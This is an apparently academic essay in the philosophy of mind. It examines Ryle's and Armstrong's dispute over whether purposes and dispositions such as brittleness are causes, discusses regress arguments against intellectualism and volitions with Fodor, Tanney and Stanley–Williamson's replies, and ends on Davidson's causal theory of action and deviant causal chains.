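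Ryle's remarks suggest that he had something like this in mind. He said that there are very few machines in nature. The solar system resembles one because it keeps repeating the same movements, but avalanches and games of billiards obey mechanical laws without being at all like the workings of a machine. So he could consistently say that men are not machines and that mechanical laws govern their bodies, and Medlin's criticism does not show that he contradicted himself. But denying that men are machines then gives little support to the view that action differs in kind from every physical process, because an avalanche is not a machine in his sense either.

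Ryle had another objection to mechanical pictures of action. We can ask what makes a bullet leave the barrel, then what makes the cartridge explode, and work back to the marksman's finger on the trigger. Ryle thought it a mistake to then ask how the marksman's mind gets his finger to move, as if the chain had an earlier mental link. In his view, the marksman squeezed the trigger without doing something else that caused the squeezing. Malcolm agreed that when a man moves his hand in the normal way, he does nothing else to make it move. But both could accept that nerve impulses move the hand, since a nerve impulse is not something a person does.

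### Serving an end and having one

In 1953 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas criticised cybernetics, arguing that a target-seeking machine serves a purpose but has none of its own. A torpedo can steer by what it detects, but Jonas held that the outcome does not matter to it as it does to an animal. He traced this difference to metabolism. A machine can stop running and still exist, but an animal must keep taking in matter from its surroundings or it will cease to exist. It therefore has needs, and it perceives and moves to meet them.

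Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, develops a similar idea, drawing on mid-twentieth-century continental philosophers who criticised cybernetics. He distinguishes the extrinsic purpose of a knife, which comes from its maker or user, from the intrinsic purposiveness of an organism, whose own activity is directed at its growth, survival and reproduction. He argues that many theorists overlooked this distinction by treating organisms like artefacts. One was the biologist Ernst Mayr, who declared in 1974 that the problem of purpose in biology was solved, because a genetic program controls an organism's goal-directed behaviour. Nahas objects that a goal must belong to someone or something, and that such theories leave out the agent whose goal it is.

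Nahas holds that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life. A gecko, for example, hides from predators, finds food and breeds, and these activities fit together over its whole life. He explains the functions of artefacts by the goals of the agents who use them, which reverses the usual order. He compares two current theories of organisms as agents. One explains purpose by the physical organisation by which an organism maintains itself. The other, which he builds on, treats agency as something biologists can observe and concentrates on what an agent's goals explain. Nahas thinks the first is too narrow about what purposes can explain, while the second risks leaving it unclear which systems have purposes.

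Jonas's appeal to metabolism faces a similar difficulty. A candle flame also draws in matter from outside and goes out when the supply stops, but nobody thinks it burns in order to stay alight. Nahas can exclude the flame more easily, because the flame lacks a range of activities that fit together. Connecting needs with everything people do on purpose is harder. When Johnson stood bareheaded in the market place, he was not meeting any bodily need. Jonas could reply that only creatures with needs can come to have other ends. That may be true of every agent we know of, but it would explain where purposes come from, and Armstrong could accept it without changing his account of what they are.

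Jonas's contrast between animals and torpedoes does not depend on physiology leaving some animal movements unexplained. Even if scientists could explain a heron's every movement by the state of its nerves, it would still starve if it caught no fish. So someone who rejects Malcolm's argument can still hold that the heron, unlike a torpedo, has a stake in whether it catches its target.

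## Whether dispositions cause the behaviour that manifests them

When a stone shatters a window, we can explain the shattering by the stone's impact or by the brittleness of the glass. Ryle and Armstrong could accept both explanations, but they disagreed about whether brittleness is a cause. The disagreement extends to people, because Ryle thought of wants and beliefs as dispositions, like brittleness. If brittleness helps to cause the shattering, a want could be a disposition, as Ryle held, and also cause what a person does, as Armstrong held.

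### The brittle glass

Ryle thought that the blow and the brittleness explain the pane's shattering in different senses. The blow is an event, and it caused the shattering. But in a sentence that Place quotes, Ryle wrote that the clause "because it was brittle" "does not report a happening or a cause". Someone who gives this explanation relies on a law-like statement, that the pane would shatter if something hit it hard enough. Ryle called such statements inference tickets. Anyone who has this ticket and sees a stone flying towards the pane may infer that it is about to shatter.

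Ryle did not object to the phrase "causal connection". *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* quotes his example of bacteriologists, who find causal connections between bacteria and diseases. He took this to mean that they establish laws, which let them infer bacteria from a disease and prevent the disease by killing the bacteria. Thinking of the law as a third, unobservable thing alongside the bacteria and the disease would be a mistake, and Ryle thought that philosophers made the same mistake about dispositions. In his view, being brittle is being liable to change in a certain way when struck, not being in a particular state.

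Geach argued that Ryle's talk of inference tickets has an absurd consequence. When a rubber band begins to lose its elasticity, the rubber changes, but on Ryle's account an inference ticket has begun to expire. Place accepts this criticism and thinks Ryle confused a relation between statements, where the truth of one entitles us to infer another, with a relation between events, where one would bring about another. Ryle could have said that glass is brittle if a blow would cause it to shatter, but he would still have had to say whether anything in the glass makes this true.

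Geach also compared Ryle to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium sends people to sleep because of its "dormitive power". Place defends Ryle by arguing that the doctor's answer is empty because the question is why opium has this effect in general. If we want to know why one patient fell asleep, it is informative to hear that he had taken something that sends people to sleep, since he might have fallen asleep from boredom instead. Similarly, "it was brittle" can be a good explanation of why one pane broke, whether or not brittleness is a cause.

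### A state of the glass

*Dispositions, states and causes* (Cummins, 1974) summarises what Armstrong called his realist theory. On this theory, being brittle means being in some state that is causally responsible for shattering when struck, or would be if something struck the object. It must be possible, at least in principle, to describe this state without dispositional words. In glass the state is the molecular bonding, which is the categorical basis of the brittleness. Someone can call the glass brittle without knowing about molecules, just as a detective can speak of the murderer before knowing who it was. The bonding exists before the glass is struck and helps to determine what the blow does. Armstrong identified the brittleness with the bonding, and so concluded that brittleness is a cause.

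Geach gave a good reason to believe that there is such a state. Suppose someone told a physicist not to look for any actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, because they differ only in what would happen if certain things were done to them. The physicist would rightly be impatient. Ryle's friend Henry Price had written that a disposition need not have a categorical basis, and that some mental dispositions may be "ultimate". According to C. B. Martin, who discussed the matter with Ryle in 1953, Ryle agreed. Geach replied that anyone who believed this would have to attribute scientists' success in looking for such differences to luck.

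This is convincing for windows and magnets, but it may not be true of every disposition. Paterson (2021) lists mass and charge as dispositions along with fragility, and physicists know of no smaller parts in an electron whose arrangement could explain its charge. Armstrong also held that calling something brittle *entails* that it has a categorical basis. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* questions this, because philosophers who understand the word still disagree about whether all dispositions have one. Armstrong could give up this claim about meaning and keep his theory of mind, which requires only that people are in fact in states that cause their behaviour.

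Armstrong's best-known charge was that Ryle's view resembles phenomenalism about material objects. According to phenomenalists, to say that there is a desk in a locked office is to say that anyone who went in would have certain experiences, such as seeing a desk. They deny that anything further in the office makes this true. Armstrong thought Ryle treated the brittleness of an unbroken pane in the same way. Place answers that Ryle explicitly rejected phenomenalism, and that phenomenalists talk about what people would observe, whereas Ryle talked about what would happen whether or not anyone observed it. For example, a pane in an empty house is brittle because a stone would shatter it.

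Place is right that Ryle was not a phenomenalist. But the resemblance that troubled Armstrong remains, since neither Ryle nor the phenomenalist explains what makes it true that something would happen. Ryle is better off than the phenomenalist because he still has a physical object, the glass, whose structure he can leave to scientists. Place thinks he was entitled to do this, since he was concerned only with what dispositional statements mean. That is fair, but it gives Ryle no reason to deny that the state the scientists find is the brittleness.

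### Two assumptions about causes

Place traces Ryle's view to two assumptions and rejects both. The first is that only events can be causes. Place holds that every event has several immediate causes. Some are standing conditions, which are already present, and one is a triggering event that completes the set. When a stone breaks brittle glass, the impact is the trigger and the brittleness is a standing condition. The second assumption is that a statement about what would happen describes nothing that exists now. But an engineer who warns a town that its dam would burst if the water rose another metre is telling the residents something about the dam as it is today.

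Correcting the first assumption does not fully settle the dispute. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that people often name states as causes, as when they say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. But he too held that only events are causes in the strict sense, and counted states and dispositions as causal conditions. Ryle agreed that there must be a triggering event, because a pane's brittleness does not explain why it broke at ten o'clock. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* points out that their real disagreement is over whether a disposition is a state at all.

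Place also argues that dispositions are causes by appealing to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the glass had not been so brittle, it would not have broken when the stone struck it, so its brittleness was a cause. But statements of this form can be true without causation. If a man's sister had not had a baby, he would not have become an uncle, yet the birth did not act on him as the stone acted on the glass. Place's argument therefore shows that the shattering depended on the brittleness, but not that the brittleness produced it.

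### The exchange in *Analysis*

The journal *Analysis* published several very short papers on this question over the next few years. Roger Squires began the exchange with the three-page "Are Dispositions Causes?" (1968). Leslie Stevenson used the same title for a paper in 1969, and Armstrong defended his view in "Dispositions are causes" (1969). Squires returned to the subject in "Are Dispositions Lost Causes?" (1970).

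A serious worry about Armstrong's position is that it may lead to a regress. Suppose a glass's brittleness is its molecular bonding. The bonding shatters the glass only when something strikes it, so the bonding has a tendency to produce shattering when there is a blow. If this tendency is another disposition, and every disposition is a state that causes its manifestations, there must be a further state behind it. That state will also have a tendency to produce its effect, and so on without end.

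Armstrong can stop the regress at the first step by saying that the laws of nature connect the bonding and the blow with the shattering, so no further state is needed to connect them. But if the laws had been different, the same bonding might not have led to shattering. This suggests that brittleness and bonding are two properties, even in a pane that has both. Armstrong could reply that the bonding would still be the same state but could not correctly be called "brittleness", just as the murderer would have been the same man if he had killed nobody.

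### A wire that goes dead when touched

Whereas Squires questioned Armstrong's view, C. B. Martin (1994) attacked the view usually attributed to Ryle, that to ascribe a disposition is to state a conditional. On this view, to say that a wire is live is to say that current would flow from it if a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", which detects when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire is dead before anything touches it, yet current would flow if a conductor touched it. Martin then reversed the device, so that it makes a live wire dead on contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but no current would flow if one did.

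David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, regarded this as a decisive refutation of the simple conditional analysis. Place was less convinced, because he doubted that any device could detect the contact without detecting a current, or act on the wire without a delay. This does not help much, because *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* describes a similar case in which a sorcerer makes a fragile glass unbreakable whenever something is about to strike it. Place's better reply is that a causal conditional holds only if other things are equal, which rules out anything that creates or removes the disposition at the crucial moment. But this condition mentions the disposition, so it does not help someone who wants to use a conditional to say what a disposition is. Tugby objected in a similar way to the claim that a waiting cat would catch a mouse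 "provided that no obstacle intervenes".

The same thing can happen with wants. Suppose an employee wants to ask for a pay rise, but the want disappears whenever his manager gives him an opening and comes back when she leaves. We would probably say that for most of the week he wanted to ask, although it was never true that he would ask if he got the chance. The want seems to be something he had and kept losing.

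Martin concluded that dispositions are real properties and that conditionals cannot explain them away. This counts against Ryle if he thought being brittle consists only in the truth of a conditional, though it is debatable whether he did. Martin's conclusion does not show that dispositions cause anything. Lewis's revised analysis is closer to Armstrong's view. He required the object to have some property which, if the object kept it long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. A live wire has such a property, and Martin's device removes it. Lewis therefore put a cause inside the object, but his analysis does not settle whether that cause is the disposition itself.

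### Two brittle panes

In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) defended a third position. They held that every disposition has a causal basis, which is the property of the object that, together with circumstances such as a blow, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. They also held that the disposition is distinct from this basis and itself causes nothing.

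Suppose one window is made of ordinary glass and another of sugar glass, the hardened sugar that film-makers use for windows that stunt performers jump through. Someone throws a stone at each, and both shatter. In the ordinary pane, strong bonds link silicon and oxygen atoms in a rigid network (structure A). In the other, much weaker bonds hold sugar molecules together (structure B). Both panes are brittle. If brittleness were identical to both A and B, then A and B would be the same property, which they are not.

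Brittleness could instead be the property of having some structure or other that makes a thing shatter when struck. Both panes have this property. But once the stone hit the first pane, structure A was enough to make it shatter, so the pane's brittleness made no further causal contribution.

Armstrong can reply that "the brittleness of this pane" is like "the captain of this team", which refers to different people when we talk about different teams. It refers to structure A in one pane and structure B in the other, and each structure causes the shattering. This fits his account of minds, which allows different physical states to play the same mental role. The drawback is that brittleness is no longer a single property that the panes share. They have different states that fit the same description.

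Place agrees with Prior and colleagues that a disposition and its basis are distinct, and gives the horsepower of an engine as an example. But he thinks the basis causes the disposition, which is in turn a cause of the manifestation. This is difficult to apply to the window. Cracks spread through the pane as its bonds break, and there seems to be no point at which the brittleness, rather than the bonds, causes them to spread.

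Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990), in *Program Explanation*, accepted that a disposition does not itself cause its manifestation but argued that it can still explain it. They compared a disposition to a computer program, which ensures that a machine goes through suitable electrical steps without being one of those steps. The brittleness of a pane of glass similarly ensures that the glass has some structure that will make it shatter when struck.

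This kind of explanation can provide information that a description of the structure leaves out. Suppose the builder would have used sugar glass if he had not had ordinary glass. Then the first window would have shattered even without structure A, but it would have survived if the pane had not been brittle. The counterfactual test that Place relied on therefore favours the brittleness, although structure A gave way. Someone studying how the cracks spread needs to know about the bonds, while someone choosing a replacement pane needs to know which materials are brittle. Jackson and Pettit seem to be right that the structure and the brittleness both explain the breakage. If so, Ryle was right that "because it was brittle" need not report a further cause, and Armstrong was right that there was a cause in the glass.

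### "Because he wanted to"

Suppose a man goes to the pub and someone says he went because he wanted to. On Ryle's view, the speaker is connecting the visit with what the man would do in various circumstances, and the event that prompted him to go may have been the clock striking six. On Armstrong's view, the speaker is referring to a state that moved the man's legs.

Armstrong has a reply to the third position, which may seem to undermine his own. If a want is a disposition, and dispositions cause nothing, then the want did nothing, which would revive Malcolm's worry that purposes never affect behaviour. Armstrong can reply, as he could to Malcolm, that the want is the particular state that moved this man. Only the more general property of being in some such state, which the man shares with everyone who wants to go to the pub, caused nothing. Jackson and Pettit could add that this general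 property still helps to explain his visit, since he would have gone even if the want had taken a slightly different form in his brain.

Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, defends a view closer to Ryle's, that dispositions are neither causes nor "causal factors". On his view, someone who says that a vase broke because, being made of glass, it was fragile mentions a causal condition, the material, as well as the disposition. If he says only that it broke because it was fragile, he tells us that it did what such things tend to do. Schroeder thinks people mistake this for a causal explanation because they know they could find the cause by inspecting the vase. But nobody yet knows, he says, the material basis of politeness or stinginess. Armstrong could answer that, long before people knew about chemical bonds, they were right to suppose that something in glass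 made it brittle.

Schroeder's argument about wants is stronger. Suppose a dinner guest passes the salt because his neighbour asks for it, and a philosopher adds that he wanted to oblige. Following Bede Rundle, Schroeder objects that we ascribe this want only because the guest passed the salt, so we have not found a second cause besides the request. He compares it to saying, after a storm has blown down a fence, that the fence was such that the storm would blow it down, which only repeats that the storm did it. Saying that the fence was rotten would add information, because we can check for rot independently of the fence's fall. Schroeder accepts that a want can also be a causal factor if we can identify it independently of the action, for example if the guest hopes to borrow money from his neighbour and has been eager to please him all evening.

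Armstrong could point out that another guest might have heard the request and ignored it, so the two guests must have differed in some way. But perhaps the second guest was sulking, and then we need not suppose that the first had any special want. The man going to the pub is a better case for Armstrong. He may have said at four o'clock that he wanted a drink, and he takes a side street when he finds the road closed. We have evidence of his want apart from his arrival, so by Schroeder's own test it can be a causal factor.

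Schroeder also objects to inventing very brief dispositions. If a stingy man gives a beggar £50 one day, saying that he was disposed to be generous for two minutes explains nothing, because we mention a disposition to show that an action belongs to a regular pattern. Like Anscombe's objection about the person who boasts from vanity only once, this counts against Ryle more than against Armstrong.

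Schroeder's own account of reasons draws on Wittgenstein. He describes buying a bicycle when he wants to go on cycling tours, wants to support the local shop and wants to look sporty to his neighbours. He cannot observe which of these wants led him to buy it. But he holds that if he sincerely gives the cycling tours as his reason, they are his reason, because in one sense a person's reason just is what he would sincerely say in justification. Ryle gave people less authority over their own motives, since he thought that a vain man is usually the last to know that he is vain. Ordinary usage seems to support Ryle. If the buyer never rode further than the end of his street, and would not have bought the bicycle if his neighbours could not see it, most people would say that he bought it because he wanted to impress them, however sincerely he talked about cycling tours.

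## Whether inner causes of intelligence lead to a regress

Someone who accepts that a want can cause an action still has to answer another of Ryle's arguments. He thought that if we explain an action's intelligence or voluntariness by an earlier event in the agent's mind, we have to explain the earlier event's own intelligence or voluntariness in the same way, and so on without end. Ryle argued this about intelligence in his second chapter and about the will in his third.

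### Considering a rule

The argument about intelligence is aimed at the intellectualist legend, on which a chef has to go over his recipe before he can cook well. It runs as follows:

1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considered a suitable rule, and considered it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is also something the agent does, and he can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So he considered the rule intelligently only if he had first considered another rule, about what to consider.
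4. The same is true of considering that other rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of considerations before acting, so if the legend were true, nobody would ever act intelligently.

Since people do act intelligently, Ryle concluded that the legend is false.

Ryle's examples show that an intellectualist cannot stop the regress by saying that the agent need only consider the rule, whether intelligently or not. A man about to swim out to a drowning person knows thousands of maxims, and his thinking would be silly if a cooking recipe came to mind. Even the right maxim is general and cannot cover every detail. A soldier may accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general because he cannot apply them. The agent therefore needs good sense both to pick a rule and to apply it, and Ryle held that accepting further rules could not supply that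 good sense.

Some readers have doubted that anyone ever believed the intellectualist legend. Tanney (2017), in *Volume Introduction*, describes how Michael Kremer tried to find out whether anyone did from the books Ryle owned and his marginal notes in them. Kremer names the philosophers G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing as intellectualists of the time.

### Acts of will

Ryle's third chapter attacks the theory that a bodily movement is voluntary because a special mental act, a volition or act of will, set the muscles going. The argument can be put like this:

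1. Whatever a person does voluntarily, he does because an act of will caused it.
2. This applies to thinking as well as moving, since a person can voluntarily concentrate on his algebra or try to compose a limerick.
3. An act of will is itself something he does in his mind, so we can ask whether it is voluntary.
4. If it is not, he cannot help willing to pull the trigger, and it would be absurd to call his pulling it voluntary.
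5. If it is, an earlier act of will caused it, and we can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end.

The regress still arises if an act of will is just a choice between alternatives, because choosing can be voluntary too, and the agent would then have to choose to choose. Ryle added that most voluntary actions do not follow any indecision, and that people sometimes choose to do something and then fail to do it.

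Ryle also considered the suggestion that acts of will are neither voluntary nor involuntary. He thought they could then be neither virtuous nor wicked, which would be a problem for moralists who base their systems on acts of will. This does not seem to follow, since we may call a man's wish to see his rival fail malicious without supposing that he decided to have it.

### A state instead of an act

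Armstrong took up Ryle's regress in his first chapter on the will, straight after treating purposive activity as activity with a mental cause. The placement suggests he meant Ryle's argument about acts of will, the one that threatens his own claim. If a walk to the pub is purposive because it has a mental cause, Ryle can ask whether that cause is purposive too.

Armstrong can reply that a purpose is a state the walker is in, not a further action. The walker doesn't perform his desire for a drink as he performs the walk, so he doesn't need a second desire to make the first one purposive. More generally, a thing can belong to a kind because of a cause that doesn't belong to that kind. For example, a mark in the sand is a footprint because a foot made it, and the foot is not itself a footprint.

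This reply also answers some of Ryle's other complaints about volitions. He asked whether anyone ever performs five quick and easy volitions between midday and lunch, or can say how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. These questions make no more sense when asked about wants, but that is no objection to wants, because a want is not an event that someone performs. Novelists never mention their characters' volitions, as Ryle observed, but they constantly mention what their characters want.

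The fourth step of the argument about the will raises the harder question for Armstrong. The walker probably did not choose to want a drink, so perhaps he cannot help walking to the pub. Ryle's own account of "voluntary" gives the best answer. If a boy ties a granny knot when he should have tied a reef knot, we decide whether he was at fault by finding out whether he knew how to tie a reef knot and whether anything, such as numb fingers, stopped him. If a boy is late for school because his bus broke down, we excuse him because the most he could do was run the rest of the way. We do not ask in either case whether the boy chose his wants. By the same standard, the walker acts voluntarily if he could have stayed at home and nothing forced him out, even though he could not help being thirsty.

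Armstrong agrees with one of Ryle's claims and answers another. Both of Ryle's regresses begin with something the agent does, either considering a rule or performing an act of will, and Armstrong agrees that no such act has to come first. He uses a similar regress to argue that some perceptions must occur without the deliberate use of a sense organ. But Ryle also held that a clown's purpose in tripping does not cause him to trip. The regresses do not support that claim, because a purpose can be a cause without being an act.

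Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, thinks Ryle was objecting to more than explanations that appeal to prior acts. He uses "causalism" for the view that behaviour is intelligent, voluntary or done from a motive only because of an inner mental cause, and he points out that Ryle attacks this view in each of three successive chapters. The intellectualist legend is a version of causalism on which the cause is an intellectual operation aimed at knowing truths. A theory on which a state of know-how causes and guides skilled behaviour would be another version, even if the know-how did not consist in knowing truths.

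Small is convincing about what Ryle opposed. But the regress argument assumes that the cause of intelligent behaviour is itself something the agent does well or badly, and a causalist who appeals to states can deny this. Ryle wrote that what distinguishes sensible operations from silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure". Armstrong can accept much of this, since on his theory a purpose guides an action such as a walk from beginning to end and so affects its procedure.

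Ryle could still ask how the right information comes to guide the walker. The man going to the pub believes many things, perhaps including that the Romans had a camp nearby, yet only his beliefs about the streets affect his route. If he had to pick out the relevant beliefs, he could do so sensibly or stupidly, and the regress would start again. So Armstrong has to say that the right beliefs usually take effect without the walker picking them out.

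### Fodor's little man

In 1968 the American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended intellectualism with a comic account of how we tie our shoes. In his account, a little man inside our head keeps a library. When we intend to tie our shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the first instruction, and presses the button on a control panel that produces the movement it describes.

Fodor's little man seems to invite Ryle's objection, since he has to read and apply the instructions intelligently. Fodor answered that the little man only stands in for processes that psychologists have not yet described. He said they should break the little man's task down into simpler ones until they reach operations the nervous system can carry out without instructions.

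A pocket calculator illustrates how such a series can end. It adds numbers in binary notation, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, so 1 and 1 make 0 with 1 to carry. One circuit produces the digit by giving an output of 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Another produces the carry by giving an output of 1 when both inputs are 1. Neither circuit looks up a rule, because its wiring determines its output.

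Fodor returned to Ryle in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he proposed that people think in an innate inner language and use it to form and test hypotheses about what English words mean. This seems to require another language for understanding the inner one. Fodor replied by comparing the inner language to a computer's machine language. A computer has to translate a program into machine language before running it, but machine language needs no further translation because its symbols correspond directly to the computer's physical states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett praised this idea in a review, writing that in a computer a command to dig "goes straight to the shovel".

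Fodor also had to explain how following a rule unconsciously differs from just behaving in a regular way. The planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but nobody thinks they are following rules. He said that a representation of the rule helps cause a rule-follower's behaviour, whereas no representation of Kepler's laws helps cause the planets' motion.

### Following a rule and conforming to one

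Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, objects that even if Fodor's regress stops, he has given no reason to think it had to start. In Fodor's model of a decision, the agent works out what he could do, predicts the likely results, ranks them, and chooses accordingly. Fodor admitted that following these steps is not part of what it means to act rationally, since angels might be rational by reflex. He also admitted that someone could follow them all and still be irrational, because his beliefs were superstitious or his calculations unsound. But he suggested that human beings may in fact need to do something of the kind.

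Tanney thinks the comparison with a computer makes this less plausible. If a brain can use its inner language correctly just because of how it is built, then a person might come to use English correctly through training and practice, without an inner language. Fodor replied that English needs an explanation because people learn it, while the inner language is innate. As Tanney says, this reply assumes that learning English requires testing hypotheses, which is the point at issue.

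She is right that showing that a process is possible does not show that it occurs. But she goes too far in arguing that, because inner deliberation is not part of the concept of rational action, it makes no sense to look for mechanisms that do the same job. People understood the word "see" long before they knew about the retina, and it still made sense to ask what happens inside the eye. Stored rules might help explain, for example, why young children say "goed" after hearing adults say "went", although a tendency to copy familiar patterns might also explain it.

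Tanney also objects that nothing follows Fodor's built-in rules. As a child, she put a cup of milk into an oatmeal cookie mixture when the recipe specified a tablespoon. The recipe helps explain what went wrong because it sets a standard that she failed to meet. Someone who follows a recipe can also misread it or use it for the wrong dish. Ryle had contrasted such rules with laws of nature, which nothing can break.

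In Fodor's computer, the symbols of the machine language bring about the next operation unless something breaks down. The computer does not consult them, so it cannot misread them. Tanney concludes that it merely conforms to the rules, and that if anyone follows them, it is the designer. She argues that if the symbols guide the computer because something inside it interprets them, Fodor's explanation again relies on a little man, and that if their physical effects are enough, saying that they represent rules adds nothing.

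Fodor could say that it does add something, since engineers who know which rule a set of symbols encodes can predict what the computer will do with numbers it has never added before. He could also point out that computers make mistakes. For example, a calculator with a faulty circuit may show that 2 and 2 make 5. But this is a mistake only because people use the calculator for arithmetic, and nothing in the circuit makes 4 the right answer. Tanney makes a similar point about money, imagining an anthropologist from Mars who takes a penny back to his laboratory to find out what gives it purchasing power.

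We therefore need to distinguish what makes an answer correct from what leads someone to give it. Suppose a girl multiplies 12 by 11 and gets 132. Arithmetic makes her answer correct, and no discovery about her brain could make 122 correct. But processes in her brain may explain how she arrived at 132, and those processes do not have to follow rules. Fodor's reply to the regress needs only an explanation of how someone arrives at an answer. Such an explanation is not a complete account of competent rule-following, which also involves a standard by which the answer can be judged right or wrong.

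### Opening a door without thinking about it

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism without requiring that people inwardly recite rules. They held that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. Someone might point at a cyclist and learn that "that is a way for me to ride", yet still fall off. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that the person must think of the way of riding "under a practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do.

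In "Knowing How", Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that Ryle's regress depends on two assumptions. One is that whenever someone does something, he uses knowledge of how to do it. The other is that whenever someone uses his knowledge that something is so, he considers that proposition. The first is true only of intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to. So the regress continues only if considering a proposition is itself an intentional action. But if it is, the second assumption is false, as an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet shows. A man who knows that he can open a door by turning the knob and pushing may use this knowledge automatically, without putting it into words even in his head.

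Stanley gave a similar reply in his 2011 book *Know How*. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, found that Stanley misquotes Ryle there. Ryle wrote that people commonly express "this point" by saying that an agent who acts intelligently is thinking what he is doing. Stanley replaced "this point" with "the intellectualist point", as if Ryle were describing his opponents' view. But Ryle accepted the everyday saying and rejected only the theory that such thinking is a separate operation. He later wrote that a tennis player absorbed in the game is thinking, because he is applying what he has learnt to each new situation.

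Ryle would therefore agree with Ginet that a man can open a door intelligently without first saying anything to himself. He disagrees with Stanley and Williamson about whether knowing a truth explains the intelligence. Bäckström and Gustafsson quote his example of a child who can recite the multiplication tables. Ryle said that the child has not learnt them properly until he can use them, for instance to work out how many toes there are in a room of six people. A child who recites "six tens are sixty" but cannot say how many toes there are seems to know the truth he needs without knowing how to use it.

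Stanley and Williamson can reply that he does not know the truth in the practical way. But they would then have to explain what the practical way adds. If it adds only the ability to use the truth when it is relevant, their reply relies on what Ryle called knowing how.

Small develops this objection with Ginet's door example. As Tanney explains Small's argument, the man probably knows several ways of opening doors, and not all of them would be intelligent on a given occasion. If a baby is asleep on the other side, for example, he ought to turn the knob slowly. Even if he picks a good way, he may carry it out badly. Stanley and Williamson therefore need to explain what makes his use of his knowledge intelligent. Small asks what they mean by saying that the knowledge guides him. If the guidance merely happens to him, it does not seem to be his own, but if he does the guiding, the regress threatens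 again.

The choice Small offers may be too narrow. A chess player who suddenly notices a threat to her queen has not usually decided to notice it. But her noticing does not merely happen to her, like a sneeze, because it depends on her training and her attention to the game, and we give her credit for it. Guidance could likewise go well or badly, and show how skilful she is, without being a further action that she had to guide. A causal theorist would have to say which processes count as the agent's own guidance, but would not have to posit another action guiding each one.

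### Where the regress has to stop

The regress defeats any theory on which every intelligent act needs an earlier intelligent act, or every voluntary act an earlier voluntary one. It therefore defeats the intellectualist legend and the theory of volitions as Ryle described them. It would also defeat a psychology that explained how people tie their shoes by positing a little man inside them, as clever as they are, but never explained the little man.

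Even if the regress argument is sound, planning can sometimes make an action intelligent. A chess player's move may be clever because she worked it out beforehand, provided she could do some of that working out without planning it first. Ryle's own explanation also has to end somewhere, and it ends with the exercise of a skill. Armstrong can agree and add that the skill is a brain state that helps to cause the performance, so the regress does not decide between their theories.

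Fodor's theory remains tenable as a hypothesis about how people come to do what they do, but it needs its own evidence. Stanley and Williamson's theory remains tenable as an account of what someone knows when he knows how to do something, though it leaves much of the intelligence of his action unexplained. Armstrong's account of purpose is also tenable, as long as he does not make having a purpose depend on an earlier purposive act. His claim that purposive thinking requires introspection comes close to doing this. If introspecting were itself purposive thinking, a person doing a sum in his head would have to introspect his introspecting, and so on. Armstrong can avoid this regress by saying that introspection is not normally a deliberate activity.

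## Whether being caused by the right mental states is enough for action

Armstrong can avoid Ryle's regress because, on his theory, a purpose causes an action but is not itself an action. His theory is a version of the causal theory of action, according to which a movement is an action because the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. Philosophers have found it very hard to specify what "in the right way" means.

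### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson gave the best-known argument for the causal theory in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He held that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that the action is of that kind. Someone who flips a switch may want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. Once we know this, we can see what the person found attractive about flipping it.

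A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In Davidson's example, a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks that exercise will help. All of this could be true even if he exercises only because he enjoys tennis. Davidson asked what entitles us to say that a man exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, and not just that he exercised *and* wanted to lose weight. He answered that the want and the belief caused him to exercise.

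Other philosophers had said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. In Melden's example, a driver raises his arm before a turn, and we understand the action once we learn that he is signalling. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action in this way. But a driver could approach a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raise his arm only to wave to a friend. He would have had a reason to signal without acting on it.

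Ryle could reply that we find out why the man exercises by considering what he would do in other circumstances, such as whether he would stop once he was thin. This usually works, but it is less helpful when either of two reasons would have been enough. Suppose a man wants a drink and wants to see a friend at the pub. He leaves for the pub because he is thirsty, having forgotten about the friend. If he had not been thirsty, he would have remembered the friend a minute later and gone anyway. He still went because he was thirsty, and the causal theory can easily explain this, since only his thirst caused him to set out.

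Davidson said the best argument that reasons are causes was that, without a satisfactory alternative, only this view promised to explain the connection between reasons and actions. He did not claim to have proved it. He also allowed that people can be wrong about which of their motives moved them. For example, someone who poisons a sick man to save him pain may also want him out of the way. Keil observes in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that calling one of these motives the cause gives us no way to find out which one it was. Even so, Davidson identified a real difference between having a reason and acting on it. That difference leaves open whether a movement caused by the right mental states must be an action.

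### The climber and the wild pigs

A movement can be caused by the right mental states without being an action, as Davidson himself showed in "Freedom to Act" (1973). He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could get rid of them by loosening his hold. This want and this belief would have given him a reason to let go, but they unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He does not let go intentionally, and he does not seem to act at all. Philosophers call such a case a deviant causal chain.

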